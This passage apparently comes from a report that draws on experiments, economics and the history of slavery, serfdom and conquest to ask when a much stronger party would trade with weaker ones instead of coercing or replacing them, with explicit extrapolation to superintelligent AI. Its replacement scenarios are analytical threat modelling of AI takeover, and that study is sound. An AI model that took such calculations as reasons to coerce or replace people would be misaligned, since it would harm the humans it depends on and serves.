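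In each session, one coercer faced five holders, who started every round with ten resources worth a point each. Subjects earned money according to their points. The holders could send the coercer any number of their resources. The coercer could then attack up to two holders, losing one point per attack. In one version, an attack destroyed the value of everything the holder had. In the other, the coercer confiscated it all, for a profit of nine points.

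Willer predicted the payments with what he called a resistance equation. Each side resists a proposal more strongly the further it falls short of that side's best hope, and less strongly the more it improves on a breakdown. The two sides settle where their resistance is equal. If p is the payment and the coercer can only destroy, the equation is:

(9 − p) / (p + 1) = p / (10 − p)

On the left side of the equation, the coercer can hope to get at most 9 and would lose 1 by carrying out the threat. On the right side, the holder hopes to pay nothing and would lose all 10 in an attack. The solution is a payment of 4.5. When the coercer can confiscate, Willer expected the holders to compete until they were paying 9.

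Emanuelson and Willer also studied threats from outside, as when a mafia charges shopkeepers for protection against local thugs. In their setup, an outsider confiscated the goods, and a protector could block each attack by giving up one point.

| Version | Predicted payment out of 10 | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| The coercer can only destroy | 4.5 | 5.39 |
| The coercer can confiscate | 9 | 8.41 |
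| The same, with a computer program as the coercer | 9 | 8.50 |
| An outsider confiscates, and a human protector decides whom to shield | 5.3 | 4.02 |
| An outsider confiscates, and a programmed protector shields everyone only if all pay 9 | 9 | 8.45 |

Each average comes from seven or eight sessions. The newer experiments had 40 subjects in each of the two versions with programs and 49 in the version with a human protector.

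In the first two rows, all the subjects were human and the rules differed only in what an attack did. The holders kept an average of 4.61 out of 10 when the coercer could destroy what they held but not take it, and 1.59 when the coercer could take it.

The measure of dependence from the earlier example gives almost the same predictions. A coercer who can only destroy gets nothing from a holder who refuses to hand anything over, so its dependence on that holder is 10. The holder would lose 10 in an attack, so its dependence on the coercer is also 10. Neither has a power advantage, and they divide the resources roughly in half. This is the balance that exchange theory describes, but the holders lost more than half of what they owned and would have kept all of it if they had never met the coercer.

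A coercer who can confiscate needs the holder's agreement much less. The resources are worth 10, and taking them costs 1. The formula D = min(V − s, c) puts the coercer's dependence on the holder at only 1, so the holder can't expect to keep more than 1. The actual figure, 1.59, is close to this.

Competition between the holders complicates this comparison. The coercer could attack only two of the five holders and profited from attacking, so holders had good reason to expect attacks on whoever paid least. They outbid one another to avoid being attacked, which helped raise the payments. A coercer who could rob all five at once would not need them to compete, since each would already expect to lose everything by paying less than 9. Willer's experiments did not test that case.

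Emanuelson and Willer see the same pattern in the history of slavery. Karl Marx and Max Weber both observed that owners exploited slaves to the extreme when new slaves were readily available. Emanuelson and Willer argue that slave estates can work like the confiscation experiment only when slaves are cheap and easy to get. This is the closest they come to discussing replacement, since an owner who can cheaply buy another slave loses little when one refuses to work or dies.

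The human protectors collected less than the equation predicted. Emanuelson and Willer suggest that the outside threat may have seemed less real, or that holders hoped the protector would shield them even if they paid little. Holders were evidently in a better position to bargain when the person asking for payment did not control the attack.

### A party that nobody can punish

We have to extrapolate from these experiments to get some idea of how a party immune to retaliation might behave. Of Molm's three restraints, fear of loss would be the first to weaken, and her subjects coerced more when they no longer risked retaliation. Dependence would also weaken if the party could take what it needed, as it did for Willer's coercers. Fairness could survive both changes, because a person can care about being fair to someone who is helpless. But Molm's undergraduates had learned their ideas of fairness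 among people who could retaliate, and her experiments can't show whether someone without that history would have similar ideas.

There is some evidence that weak parties resist strong ones anyway. In *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment*, weak players punished strong partners only slightly less often than weak ones. If people generally behaved like this, even a very strong party would have to expect some resistance. The experimenters contrast their players with cleaner fish, among which females never punish the larger males. A player who provoked a strong partner lost a small, known sum of money, whereas a female fish that provokes a male doesn't know how much harm she will suffer and could die. Every punishment in the game was also the same size, so players couldn't escalate. People facing a party that could kill them would probably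 behave more like the fish.

Theories of deterrence don't settle the matter either. *Coercive Capability in Conflict* contrasts bilateral deterrence theory, which predicts more punitive tactics when power is unequal than when it is equal, with conflict spiral theory, which predicts fewer. Both theories concern bargainers who can punish each other. *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior* reports that deterrence predictions held when the cost of escalation was low or high, but not when it was intermediate. Since results varied this much within one set of experiments, we should be cautious about applying them to superintelligent AI, which is far outside the tested range.

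All these subjects were also safer than the word "coercion" suggests. The experimenter decided what they could take, paid them at the end, and let them go home. A student who lost every point still kept the money in her bank account, and the coercer could not change the program to allow a third attack. The experimenter's rules therefore allowed a small amount of force and ruled out the rest. No experiment let a subject remove another subject and replace that person with something more productive.

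In Willer's design, holders received ten new resources at the start of every round, however much they had lost in the last one. They could not respond to confiscation by producing less, hiding what they had or giving up work, so a coercer who took everything did not lose anything later by doing so. The design therefore left out a loss that might restrain even an invulnerable robber.

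## When is it cheaper for a stronger party to trade than to take?

Outside Willer's laboratory, a farmer who has lost a harvest to robbers may plant less next year, hide the crop or leave. A robber who plans to come back has to weigh that future loss against what he can take now, even if nobody can punish him.

Some economists have studied when people trade and when they fight, without assuming that police or courts rule out force. The basic comparison is simple. Let p be the price of buying something, c the cost of taking it by force, and L the value today of the future supply that force would destroy. A party that cares only about its own gain takes rather than buys when:

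c + L < p

In the earlier example, seizure cost the expert 10. Suppose the client charges 30 for the materials. If the client would keep producing after a seizure, L is zero, so seizure costs only 10 and the expert takes the materials. If the client would stop producing, and the expert values the lost supply at 25, then L is 25 and seizure costs 35, so buying is cheaper.

The expert's need for the materials affects this comparison only through L, because needing them badly makes force more costly only if force would stop the supply. The client can't charge more than c + L, so when force would cost little, a stronger party may trade peacefully for years while paying very little.

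### Two ways to make a living

Economists, like exchange theorists, mostly left force out of their theories. Hirshleifer, in *The Dark Side of the Force*, complained that the words "crime", "war" and "politics" don't appear in the index of Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics*. He thought there were two main ways to make a living: producing things to exchange with others, and appropriating what others have produced. These take different skills, as tilling land does from capturing it. Production and exchange increase total wealth, whereas predation only redistributes it, minus whatever the struggle wastes.

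Because fighting is wasteful, there should usually be some deal that both sides prefer to a fight. Hirshleifer contrasted the economist Ronald Coase, whose theorem implies that people never pass up a mutually advantageous exchange, with Niccolò Machiavelli, who wrote that good soldiers can always get gold. The two views can be combined. Hirshleifer argued that the possibility of conflict influences exchange itself, as when a country's success in diplomacy depends on what would happen in a war. The parties may well reach a deal, but it will favour whoever would do better in the fight.

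Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, modelled parties who divide their efforts between production and coercion. He found that they can cooperate even if they meet only once, but that one party may still dominate the other when they do. In his model, the more productive a party's resources are, the less power it has, other things being equal. For example, if one potter is much more skilled than another, the skilled potter gives up many good pots for each day of weapons practice and the unskilled one gives up only a few bad ones, so the unskilled potter has more reason to arm.

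This reverses Emerson's prediction. In exchange theory, a skilled potter has power because others depend on the pots. Once each side can choose to arm, the skilled potter gives up more pots by arming than a less skilled one would, and can end up weaker as a result. This result assumes that the parties differ in productivity but fight equally well, so it doesn't cover cases where one party is better at both.

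### Buying and seizing Native American land

Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, applied the comparison to land disputes between Native Americans and white settlers. According to a summary by the International Center for Law & Economics, they found that treaties were frequent and battles rare from the founding of the United States until about 1830, after which warfare gradually became the usual way to settle disputes. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* similarly reports that treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, but battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. After the Civil War, the number of battles rose sharply and treaties ceased.

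Anderson and McChesney explained this by the costs of fighting and bargaining. At first, fighting was expensive for the settlers. In 1792, Thomas Jefferson wrote that war with the Indians was too serious a risk to take for a few intruders, whose settlements would cost other citizens a thousand times their value in taxes. Bargaining was also fairly easy in the East. Shawn Regan's *Raiding and Trading in the American West*, in The American Conservative, explains that the eastern tribes were mostly farmers with clear land rights that other tribes recognised. Nations on the Great Plains followed the bison herds, which made it harder to establish who could sell which land.

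The other main change was the standing army. Settlers who wanted land had previously had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias, so they bore much of the cost. Once there was a standing army, they could lobby the government to fight for them at taxpayers' expense. Anderson and McChesney, as quoted by Consortium News, added that a standing army creates "a class of professional soldiers whose personal welfare increases with warfare". War could therefore become cheaper for the people who wanted it even while the country as a whole still lost by it.

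The timing fits this explanation only roughly. Reason dates the standing army to the Mexican War of the 1840s, and Regan dates it to the years after the Civil War. The army also shrank for about a decade after 1867, a period of heavy fighting. The settler population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870, and railways brought settlers into land that the Plains nations still held. Because these changes overlapped, we can't say how much of the fighting was due to the army. The economist Thomas DiLorenzo went further than Anderson and McChesney and blamed the federal government for a "culture of violence" in the West. History News Network's *False Premises in a False Narrative Built on False Evidence* (2010) dismissed this claim as false.

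Counting treaties also exaggerates how peaceful the early period was. In 1835, a group of Cherokee signed a treaty giving up the nation's land in Georgia. The Cherokee Nation protested that the treaty was invalid, but the army marched its people west anyway, on the Trail of Tears. A count of treaties and battles records this removal as a treaty. Even where both sides accepted a sale, the buyer's army could affect the price. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, concluded from the treaties that the government used its military superiority to pay less for Indian land. The government had still paid some $800 million in total by the twentieth century, according to an essay from the Independent Institute.

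It also mattered that the settlers wanted land. A fur trader who kills hunters or drives them away loses the furs they would have supplied. But land remains when its owners leave, so L was close to zero. Once the cost of fighting fell, nothing else in the comparison protected the owners. The settlers removed them and started farms, which this report calls replacement.

### Why a bandit might settle down

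The economist Mancur Olson thought that a robber's concern for future supply could explain the origin of government. In the 1920s, warlords controlled much of China. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed his subjects heavily but also used his army to suppress bandits, and he defeated a large roving band led by a man called White Wolf. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), Olson asked why most people in Feng's territory seemed to prefer him, even though White Wolf would rob them and leave while Feng robbed them continuously.

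Olson argued that a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, because the next bandit would take it. People who expect to lose everything produce little, and eventually there is little to steal. A stationary bandit, who controls a territory and keeps other thieves out, will collect more over time if he takes only part of what people produce. He also gains by forbidding murder and maiming, since the victims would be people he taxes.

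For example, suppose a village would produce 100 if nobody taxed it, and produces one unit less for every percentage point of tax. A tax of 100 percent brings in nothing, because nobody works. A tax of 10 percent brings in 9, and a tax of 50 percent brings in 25, the most a ruler can get. The ruler may also pay for improvements. In Olson's example, a ruler who receives a third of any increase in income will spend a dollar on roads or order as long as it raises total income by at least three dollars.

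Olson didn't think this made autocrats generous. At a tax of 50 percent, the villagers in the example produce only half of what they could and keep half of that. The ruler would stop there only because a higher tax would bring him less. Olson believed that the Bourbon kings of France, the Habsburg kings of Spain and, eventually, the Roman Empire had taxed as much as they could. He compared a stationary bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than to a wolf that preys on elk. The comparison also fits a case he didn't discuss, in which the rancher could earn more by growing wheat and so gets rid of the herd.

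The ruler's restraint also depends on how long he expects to rule. If he cares only about the next year, he gains by confiscating any asset worth more than the tax it would yield that year. In the extreme case, he behaves like a roving bandit. Olson thought this was why subjects could sincerely say "long live the king", and why they might welcome a dynasty even though the king's son was unlikely to be the best ruler. An absolute ruler can promise never to confiscate anything, but there is no judge above him to enforce the promise.

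Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson treats the ruler almost as a profit-maximiser, and cites Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. Both securely controlled a large territory, yet their policies led to famines among the peasants whose harvests they relied on. Olson recognised that autocrats want military power and prestige as well as palaces, but in his theory they still maximise revenue to pay for these things. A ruler who wants to remake society may accept an enormous loss of revenue to do it. L restrains a stronger party only to the extent that the party values the supply more than whatever it would gain by destroying it.

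### How patient does the stronger party have to be?

Economists describe how far ahead a party looks with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value of next period's gain compared with the same gain now. At 0.5, a gain of 100 on the next visit is worth 50 today, and the same gain on the visit after that is worth 25. The factor can also include the chance that there will be no next visit, so a ruler who might lose power behaves like an impatient one.

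Suppose an armed trader regularly visits a village that keeps goods worth 90 to him in store. He can buy them for 30, which nets him 60 on every visit. Or he can take them at a cost of 5, which nets him 85. After a raid, the villagers will keep goods worth only 10, so later raids will net him 5 each. If δ is his discount factor, trading on every visit is worth 60 + 60δ + 60δ² and so on, which adds up to 60/(1 − δ). He therefore does at least as well by trading when:

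60/(1 − δ) ≥ 85 + 5δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 60 ≥ 85 − 80δ, so δ must be at least 25/80, or 0.3125. A trader who values the next visit only a third as much as this one would still buy, because he gives up 25 today to gain an extra 55 on every later visit.

Longer time horizons can lead parties to fight instead of settling, as Garfinkel and Skaperdas note in *Economics of Conflict*. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, studied parties who could not make complete contracts about the future. In their model, open conflict became more likely as the future became more important, and a laboratory experiment confirmed the prediction. An armed truce leaves both sides where they were, and they have to keep paying for weapons. Winning a war can benefit the winner for years, so a patient party has more reason to accept the losses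 from fighting.

These findings are compatible with Olson's because they concern a different effect of force. Olson's bandit destroys future income by taking too much, whereas the winner of a war captures it. Both effects appear if the trader has a third choice, which is to replace the villagers. He would lose 50 on the first visit, even counting the store he seized, but gain 90 on every later visit.

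| What the trader does | Value if δ is 0.2 | Value if δ is 0.5 | Value if δ is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trades on every visit | 75 | 120 | 600 |
| Raids on every visit | 86.25 | 90 | 130 |
| Replaces the villagers | −27.5 | 40 | 760 |

An impatient trader does best by raiding, a moderately patient one by trading, and a very patient one by replacing the villagers. With these numbers, replacement becomes more profitable than trade when δ reaches about 0.79. If replacement netted less than 60 a visit, no amount of patience would make it worthwhile. Patience therefore protects the villagers only if they are the best long-term source of what the trader wants. This condition also matters for a superintelligence.

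### Trading with armed caravans

In Olson's theory, the stronger party stays in one place. *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007) studies a harder case, in which the strong could raid and leave while the weak had to stay put. In the second half of the nineteenth century, caravans travelled from the coast of Angola into the interior of west central Africa to get ivory, beeswax and wild rubber for European exporters. They brought cloth, beads, gin, tobacco and guns. Most commonly they had 70 or 80 people, but they ranged from tens to thousands. Leeson's evidence comes from the reports of about 20 European travellers, many of them traders.

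The caravans were often stronger than the villages they visited. Most villages had no defences, and their only source of modern guns was the caravans, which seldom supplied any. A caravan could choose weak targets, fetch more men from the coast, and escape with what it stole. Some caravans did all this. The British traveller Verney Cameron wrote that caravans lived by robbery in areas where people had no guns, and that some caravan leaders let their men loot instead of paying them.

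The villagers could do little to punish a caravan. If the strong party stays in one place and the weak can move, the weak can boycott it, as medieval merchants could boycott a city that mistreated them. But a village that refused to deal with a violent caravan could still be robbed when the caravan came back. Leeson also pointed out that most economic models of violent theft let both sides invest in weapons, and in those models a party that can't invest in them gets robbed.

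Leeson described the problem as a game in which the villagers move first, choosing whether to produce a surplus for trade or little more than they need to live on. The caravan then chooses whether to stay at home, trade or plunder. If there is a surplus, the caravan gains most by plundering it. If there is hardly anything to take, the journey isn't worth making. Villagers who foresee this produce little more than they need, and the caravan stays at home. The villagers are safe from robbery, but both sides miss out on the gains from trade.

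A great deal of trade took place. By the end of the century, producers in the remote interior were supplying close to $4 million a year in legal exports through Angola. Leeson thought that credit and tribute explained how villages managed to trade with people who could have robbed them.

### Keeping the store empty

Caravans paid villagers in advance for rubber, wax and ivory. The villagers had not yet gathered these goods, so a caravan that arrived with weapons would find very little to steal. But it could leave cloth and tobacco as payment and come back later for the rubber.

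The trader in the earlier example needed some patience to refrain from raiding, because the village had goods worth 90 in store. If the villagers keep only 10 in store, even his first raid nets him just 5. Suppose he could earn 10 by staying at home. With a discount factor of 0.2, he won't raid, because he would earn more at home. He won't lend either, because he would have to pay 30 now for goods worth 90 on his next visit, and those are worth only 18 to him today. With a factor of 0.5, the future goods are worth 45 today, so lending nets him 15, more than he would get by staying at home or raiding.

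An empty store therefore gives an impatient trader nothing to gain by raiding, though it doesn't make him honest, and credit lets the villagers go on trading with patient traders. Leeson's model is slightly simpler, because it discounts the whole gain from trade, but it has the same result. Caravans that would have been a threat stay at home, and only those patient enough to wait for repayment make the journey.

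Credit also gave a caravan more to lose by hurting people. In *Self-enforcing arrangements in African political economy*, Leeson (2005) describes how debt turned villagers from targets into productive assets, since they had to be alive and well to repay. When the caravan returned, the goods waiting for it already belonged to it, so it had little more to gain from a fight. It couldn't take back the cloth, alcohol and tobacco it had given in exchange, because they were mostly gone by then.

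Force still played a part in this arrangement. Villagers who had received their cloth might have been tempted not to collect any rubber. In Leeson's model they do collect it, because the caravan would otherwise plunder whatever they have. The caravan's strength made ordinary trade dangerous, but it also helped credit work by making the villagers' promise to repay believable.

The travellers' reports support much of this account. The Portuguese trader Henrique Augusto Dias de Carvalho wrote that giving credit was indispensable to successful trade in the region. The German traveller Paul Pogge reported that traders sometimes had to wait months or years for repayment, which fits Leeson's claim that villagers deliberately delayed it to keep their stores low. The reports rarely mention credit in the first half of the century, when the slave trade was more important, but often do in the second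 half, when ivory, rubber and wax had become the main goods.

This change over time is probably Leeson's best evidence, because he can explain why credit would protect sellers of rubber better than people whom traders wanted as slaves. But European demand and the number of travellers writing about the region may also have changed, and either could affect the pattern he describes. The travellers' reports can show that credit was common among villages that traded, but few visitors would have been able to write about a village that raiders had destroyed. Leeson also argues that lenders would protect their debtors against other caravans. In the case he cites, traders had three caravans plundered after a business dispute, which shows that traders punished people who wronged them but not that they protected villagers.

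Even when credit kept the peace, it didn't guarantee villagers a good price. Leeson accepts that a caravan with no competitors could pay them barely more than they would get by not trading at all. Some villages did much better. Cameron complained of people who already had so much cloth that they would sell him nothing, or asked more than he could afford. Those villagers had frequent contact with the coast and could sell to other buyers, so Emerson would have expected them to get a better price. The empty store reduced the gain from force, and competition between buyers improved the terms.

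### Goods that a village could not hide

Villages could leave rubber in the forest until a buyer had paid for it, but they could not do this with everything they owned. Some held much of their wealth in livestock and slaves, which made a raid worthwhile even for a caravan that found no rubber. Patient caravans might still prefer to lend to these villages, but impatient ones would plunder them rather than stay at home.

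Leeson thought that these villages used tribute to recover some of their losses. Before trading, a caravan had to give the headman a present, such as an ox, some alcohol or a few yards of cloth. The trader António da Silva Porto wrote that this was necessary "to open the door". Caravans that had come to plunder ignored the demand, so tribute worked like an insurance premium paid only by the caravans least likely to cause damage. Villages often asked for things they could consume quickly, or for novelties such as watches that had no resale value on the coast, so that the tribute didn't give the next caravan more to steal.

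Suppose one caravan in five plunders the village and does 40 worth of damage. The other four can cover this by paying 10 each. A patient caravan that values trade on credit at 50 and a raid at 35 will pay up to 15 for permission to trade, so the village can recover its whole loss. But if half of all caravans plunder, each peaceful one would have to pay 40, which is more than the 15 it is willing to pay, so the village can recover only part of the damage.

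It is less clear why a strong caravan would pay tribute at all. The village could threaten not to trade on credit, but carrying out that threat could lead the caravan to rob it. Leeson replies that a village loses less by sticking to its demand when few caravans are peaceful. That is also when tribute covers the smallest share of its losses. Some headmen had better leverage because they controlled the only canoe at a river crossing or could refuse to provide guides. The caravan needed their cooperation, which it couldn't simply seize like goods.

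Both practices thus depended on what the caravans wanted. Credit protected villagers when the caravan wanted goods that didn't exist yet and that only the villagers would gather. It also had to be too costly for the caravan to stay and force them to work, which Leeson's model doesn't consider. Slave traders wanted the villagers themselves, so villagers could not protect themselves by leaving goods uncollected. A slave raid might ruin a village's production for years, but that was no loss to a trader who had no use for its ivory.

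Debt didn't always protect people from this either. The explorer David Livingstone recorded that a trader named Hassani got a chief into debt and took ten goats and ten men when the chief couldn't repay.

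## When does being needed invite force?

Rubber traders and slave traders in Angola both needed the villagers, but the slave traders needed them in a way that made force profitable. Slavery and serfdom are the largest body of evidence that a stronger party may use force against people it needs. They also show that some kinds of work are much harder to get by force than others.

### Needing people without owing them anything

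In exchange theory, people who keep accepting benefits without returning them fall under the giver's power. Blau noticed an exception in the Kula, a ceremonial exchange of valuables that the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski had described among Pacific islanders. A chief depended on commoners' contributions to support his household and staff but remained their superior. The first gift in the Kula always went to the chief, so he sometimes owed a commoner a gift, though this debt didn't lower his standing either.

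In Blau's explanation, commoners owed the chief a continuous debt for his leadership and repaid it with tribute. A chief with established power could also use what people gave him to provide benefits that strengthened his power. The case shows that a powerful person can depend on others without coming under their power, but not that need provokes force, since force plays no part in Blau's explanation. A chief may have avoided coming under commoners' power partly because he needed them as a group but could spare any one of them. Blau made a similar point about large employers, who need a labour force but can plan for the loss of individual workers.

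Max Weber had made the point more generally in *Economy and Society*, published after he died in 1920. In the chapter on bureaucracy, he asked whether officials gain power because a modern state can't do without them, and answered that being indispensable doesn't determine who has power. If it did, slaves would have held power wherever they did the work that free people looked down on. He gave the same answer to socialists who expected industrial workers to gain power because the economy needed them.

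Slavery in the American South is a clear example. Wahl's *Slavery in the United States* puts the market value of nearly 4 million slaves at close to $4 billion just before the Civil War, or about $1,000 each. That price shows how much owners valued the work. But while an employer has to offer more or find someone else when a free worker refuses the terms, an owner could whip a slave who refused. Slaves did have some power, since they could work slowly, break tools or run away. Because they were worth so much, owners had as much reason to keep them from leaving as to keep them alive.

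### Free land and bound peasants

Owners may want to bind people because their labour is scarce. Domar (1970) developed this idea from Russian history in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom*. Moscow spent 50 of the 103 years from 1492 to 1595 at war with Poland-Lithuania and Sweden. It could not pay for its armies out of taxes, so it gave its soldiers estates and expected them to live off the work of peasants. But after Russia began conquering the Volga region in 1552, many peasants left central Russia for better soil, and landowners competed fiercely for those who stayed. The peasants had been free before 1550, but the government gradually took away their right to move, and a hundred years later they were serfs.

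To see why landowners wanted this, suppose a peasant family can grow 100 sacks of grain on free land. It won't work for a landowner who pays less than 100, and a landowner who pays 100 has nothing left. Giving the landowners all the land changes little as long as peasants can move, because the landowners would bid against each other until the wage was close to 100. If the government forbids peasants to move, the bidding stops. A family that can live on 50 sacks then has to hand over the other 50. Some Russian serfs survived while working for themselves half the time or less, so the surplus must have been large.

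Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can't all exist together, though any two of them can. The American North had free land and free farmers, and most of its farms were small enough for a family to run. Russia had free land and a class of landowners, and it bound the peasants to the land. Where land is scarce, landowners can live off the rent that free tenants pay.

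Emerson would have predicted that the Russian peasants had more power than the landowners, who badly needed them, because the peasants could easily go elsewhere. In the labour market, they did have more power. Their strong bargaining position made serfdom worth imposing, so the landowners used the state to remove the peasants' alternatives. The weaker parties in Emerson's fourth balancing operation also remove the stronger party's alternatives, but they do so without the state.

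Domar also worked out when an owner would gain by freeing a slave. Let Pf be what a free worker produces and Ps what a slave produces, Wf the free worker's wage and Ws the cost of keeping a slave. An owner who cares only about profit will free the slave only if:

Pf − Ps > Wf − Ws

The left side is the output lost by using slaves, who have less reason to work well, and the right side is the saving on wages. Suppose that a free worker produces 100, a slave produces 90, and a slave costs 50 to keep. If labour is scarce and the free wage is 95, slavery loses 10 in output and saves 45 in wages. If labour is plentiful and the free wage is 55, slavery still loses 10 but saves only 5, so the owner does better by hiring free workers. Domar wrote that slaves in such an overpopulated society "become free provided they stay poor".

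Free land doesn't always lead to serfdom, as the American North shows, and Domar accepted that his model could not predict what a government would do. Landowners' interests could also differ. Russia's great magnates long opposed restrictions on peasants' movement because they could attract peasants from smaller estates by offering privileges and protection. Being needed served the peasants well while several strong parties competed for them, but they lost their most powerful allies when Ivan the Terrible and the civil wars after his reign weakened the magnates.

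The Dutch scholar Herman Nieboer had made much the same argument about free land in 1900, and evidence from West Africa gives it some support. Austin (2009), in *Factor markets in Nieboer conditions*, reports that land there was generally abundant before colonial rule, and that large farms had no advantage over small ones. People therefore had little reason to rent land or work for wages, and slaves were the most widely traded factor of production.

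### How scarcity can raise or lower coercion

When population falls, Domar's peasants become worth more to rival employers, who may pay them better, and to lords, who may bind them. His model can't say which effect will be stronger. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, built a model that includes both, starting with a single employer and a single worker:

1. The employer decides how much to spend on "guns", which stand for anything that makes refusal worse for the worker, such as guards, confiscated identity papers or friendly courts. He also offers a wage if the work succeeds and may threaten a punishment if it fails.
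2. The worker accepts or refuses. If she refuses, she suffers a harm of g, escapes, and gets her outside option u. Refusing is therefore worth u − g to her.
3. If she accepts, she chooses her effort, a, which is the chance that the work succeeds.
4. If the work succeeds, the employer sells the product at the market price and pays the wage.

The employer has to offer the worker only as much as she would get by refusing, so each extra unit of harm he can threaten lets him cut the wage for success by one unit. He pays no wage for failure, so he saves this amount only when the work succeeds. His average saving is therefore a × g, the probability of success times the harm he can threaten. A threat of 10 saves him 9 on average if the worker succeeds nine times in ten, but only 3 if she succeeds three times in ten. Because harder work makes success more likely, guns are more useful to an employer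 who wants more effort.

Employers therefore use more coercion when the product is worth more. Workers in an ordinary labour market often gain from joining a productive firm, but in this model a coerced worker is worse off with a more productive employer. A market in slaves therefore hurts slaves, because the most productive owners will pay the most for them.

Employers coerce workers less when the workers have better outside options, even though those workers are more tempted to leave. An employer has to pay such a worker more for each success, so he asks for less effort. Less effort means fewer successes to pay for, so he saves less by making threats.

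When labour is scarce, less output reaches the market and prices rise. Each worker's output is then worth more, which encourages coercion. Scarcity also raises wages in towns and other places where people work freely, which improves a worker's outside option and discourages coercion. Coercion increases if the value of her output rises by more than her outside option does.

For example, suppose a plague raises the value of what a worker can produce from 100 to 130. If the wage in a nearby town rises from 40 to 90, the gap between the two values narrows from 60 to 40 and coercion falls. If there is no large town within reach and the worker's outside option rises only from 40 to 50, the gap widens to 80 and coercion increases, even though the worker is equally valuable to the employer in both cases.

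A worker's outside option also depends on how other employers behave, since someone who escapes from one may fall into the hands of another. Let w be the wage where nobody uses force, G the average level of coercion, and γ the chance that an escaped worker ends up with another coercive employer. Then:

u = w − γG/(1 − γ)

Each unit of coercion by other employers lowers the worker's outside option by one unit if γ is 0.5, and by four units if γ is 0.8. Having many possible masters therefore doesn't help a worker if all of them use force. In Emerson's examples, a second lender or a new playmate gives the weaker party more power because neither prevents people from leaving.

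The model assumes that the law permits coercion and that employers don't compete to recruit workers, as when slavers capture people or serfs are born on an estate. Acemoglu and Wolitzky recognise that politics often decides whether coercion begins or ends, so their model is better at explaining how heavily employers will use a power they already have.

### Two halves of Europe after the Black Death

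The plague that reached western Europe in the late 1340s made labour scarce, and serfdom there declined or failed to return. When population fell in eastern Europe, lords tightened their hold on peasants in what historians call the second serfdom. Naked Capitalism's *Labour Scarcity and Labour Coercion* (2018) outlines the dispute about why the outcomes differed. Michael Postan, and later Douglass North and Robert Thomas, argued that western peasants gained their freedom because they could move to vacant farms or urban workshops. Robert Brenner rejected every explanation based on the supply of labour.

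Acemoglu and Wolitzky can explain the difference while still treating labour supply as a cause. In the West, labour scarcity greatly improved peasants' options elsewhere. In the East, the fall in population coincided with strong western demand for eastern crops, which made peasants' work more valuable to their lords. Eastern towns were also few and weak, so peasants who ran away had fewer places to go.

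This explanation is plausible, but Acemoglu and Wolitzky did not check it against crop prices and town wages in the two regions. The comparison is also an imperfect test because the events were far apart in time. Russian peasants lost their freedom gradually, two to three centuries after the Black Death, and Domar thought western serfdom was already declining by 1300, when labour was plentiful.

Domar admitted that his hypothesis did little to explain why serfdom didn't return to England after the plague. He wondered whether landowners had switched to sheep, which need few workers, but English wool exports fell by 27 percent between 1350 and 1400. He therefore suggested a political reason. The plague had not hit every estate equally, so landowners who had lost most of their peasants would have welcomed free movement, while those who had lost few would have opposed it. This fits well with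 the importance of outside options, since a runaway peasant could go to a lord with empty farms.

Klein and Ogilvie's *Was Domar Right?* provides better evidence that demand for labour encourages coercion. It studied 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757. Because all the villages belonged to one serf society, differences between political systems could not explain the results. Coercion was generally higher where labour was scarcer relative to land, although the effect shrank as land became more plentiful. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also cite work by Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman on nineteenth-century Britain, where workers who broke their contracts could go to prison under the Master and Servant Acts. The effects of changes in labour demand there were consistent with the model.

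There is less evidence that good alternatives reduce coercion. Acemoglu and Wolitzky mention a finding by Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson that Europeans were more likely to set up coercive institutions in densely populated colonies. But this could have another cause. If employers have to buy guns before they find workers, a shortage of workers leaves more guns idle, which makes coercion less profitable even if workers' alternatives don't improve.

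Armed groups face a similar problem when they recruit. In *the economics of child soldiering*, Blattman (2010) describes a theory he developed with Bernd Beber, in which able people know they could do well elsewhere, so they run away if a group coerces them. The group can therefore trick or threaten only less able people into fighting. By this reasoning, ability protects someone only if they can escape and have somewhere better to go.

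### Work that fear spoils

Some work is hard to get by force even from people who can't escape. *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (Fenoaltea, 1984) distinguishes work that mainly takes effort from work that mainly takes care. An overseer can easily see whether someone is carrying ore and can use pain to make them carry more. It is much harder to see whether someone is pruning a vine well, and pain may make them prune worse. Fenoaltea drew on psychological research in which anger improved people's performance at physical tasks but not at mental ones. He therefore expected slave owners to use close supervision and punishment for work that takes effort, and ordinary rewards for work that takes care.

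Mistreated workers can also do more damage in some jobs than in others. By Fenoaltea's figures, a Roman slave who cost about 2,000 sesterces could tend vines that had cost about 10,000 to plant. An American slave worked with about $200 of buildings, animals, tools and other property that carelessness or malice could easily damage. That was only an eighth of the price of a prime field hand, so a cotton planter risked much less than a Roman vineyard owner by making his workers hate him.

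The division of labour in mines and ships fits this account. At the silver mines of Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, unfree workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it from the rock were all free. Galley slaves are the best-known example of workers driven by fear, but the technically superior rowing method required skilled oarsmen. After slavery was abolished in the American South, turpentine farms were the last employers to rely on pain, apart from those that used prison gangs.

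Acemoglu and Wolitzky explain the same pattern by what workers choose to learn. If a slave gets better at work that is useful only to his present owner, the owner gains more by coercing him. The slave therefore has reason to avoid learning that work, and perhaps even to sabotage the owner's equipment. But he has reason to learn skills that would earn him a living elsewhere, because they improve his outside option. Both explanations imply that an owner who needs skilled work may get little of it by force.

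### What skilled captives gained

An owner who can't get careful work by punishment can offer the worker better food, some money or more independence without freeing him. The table extends the earlier example by adding a craftsman whose work suffers badly under punishment. A free craftsman produces 100 and earns 95 when labour is scarce, as a free field hand does.

| Worker | Produces | Costs the employer or owner | Profit |
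|---|---|---|---|
| Free worker when labour is scarce | 100 | 95 | 5 |
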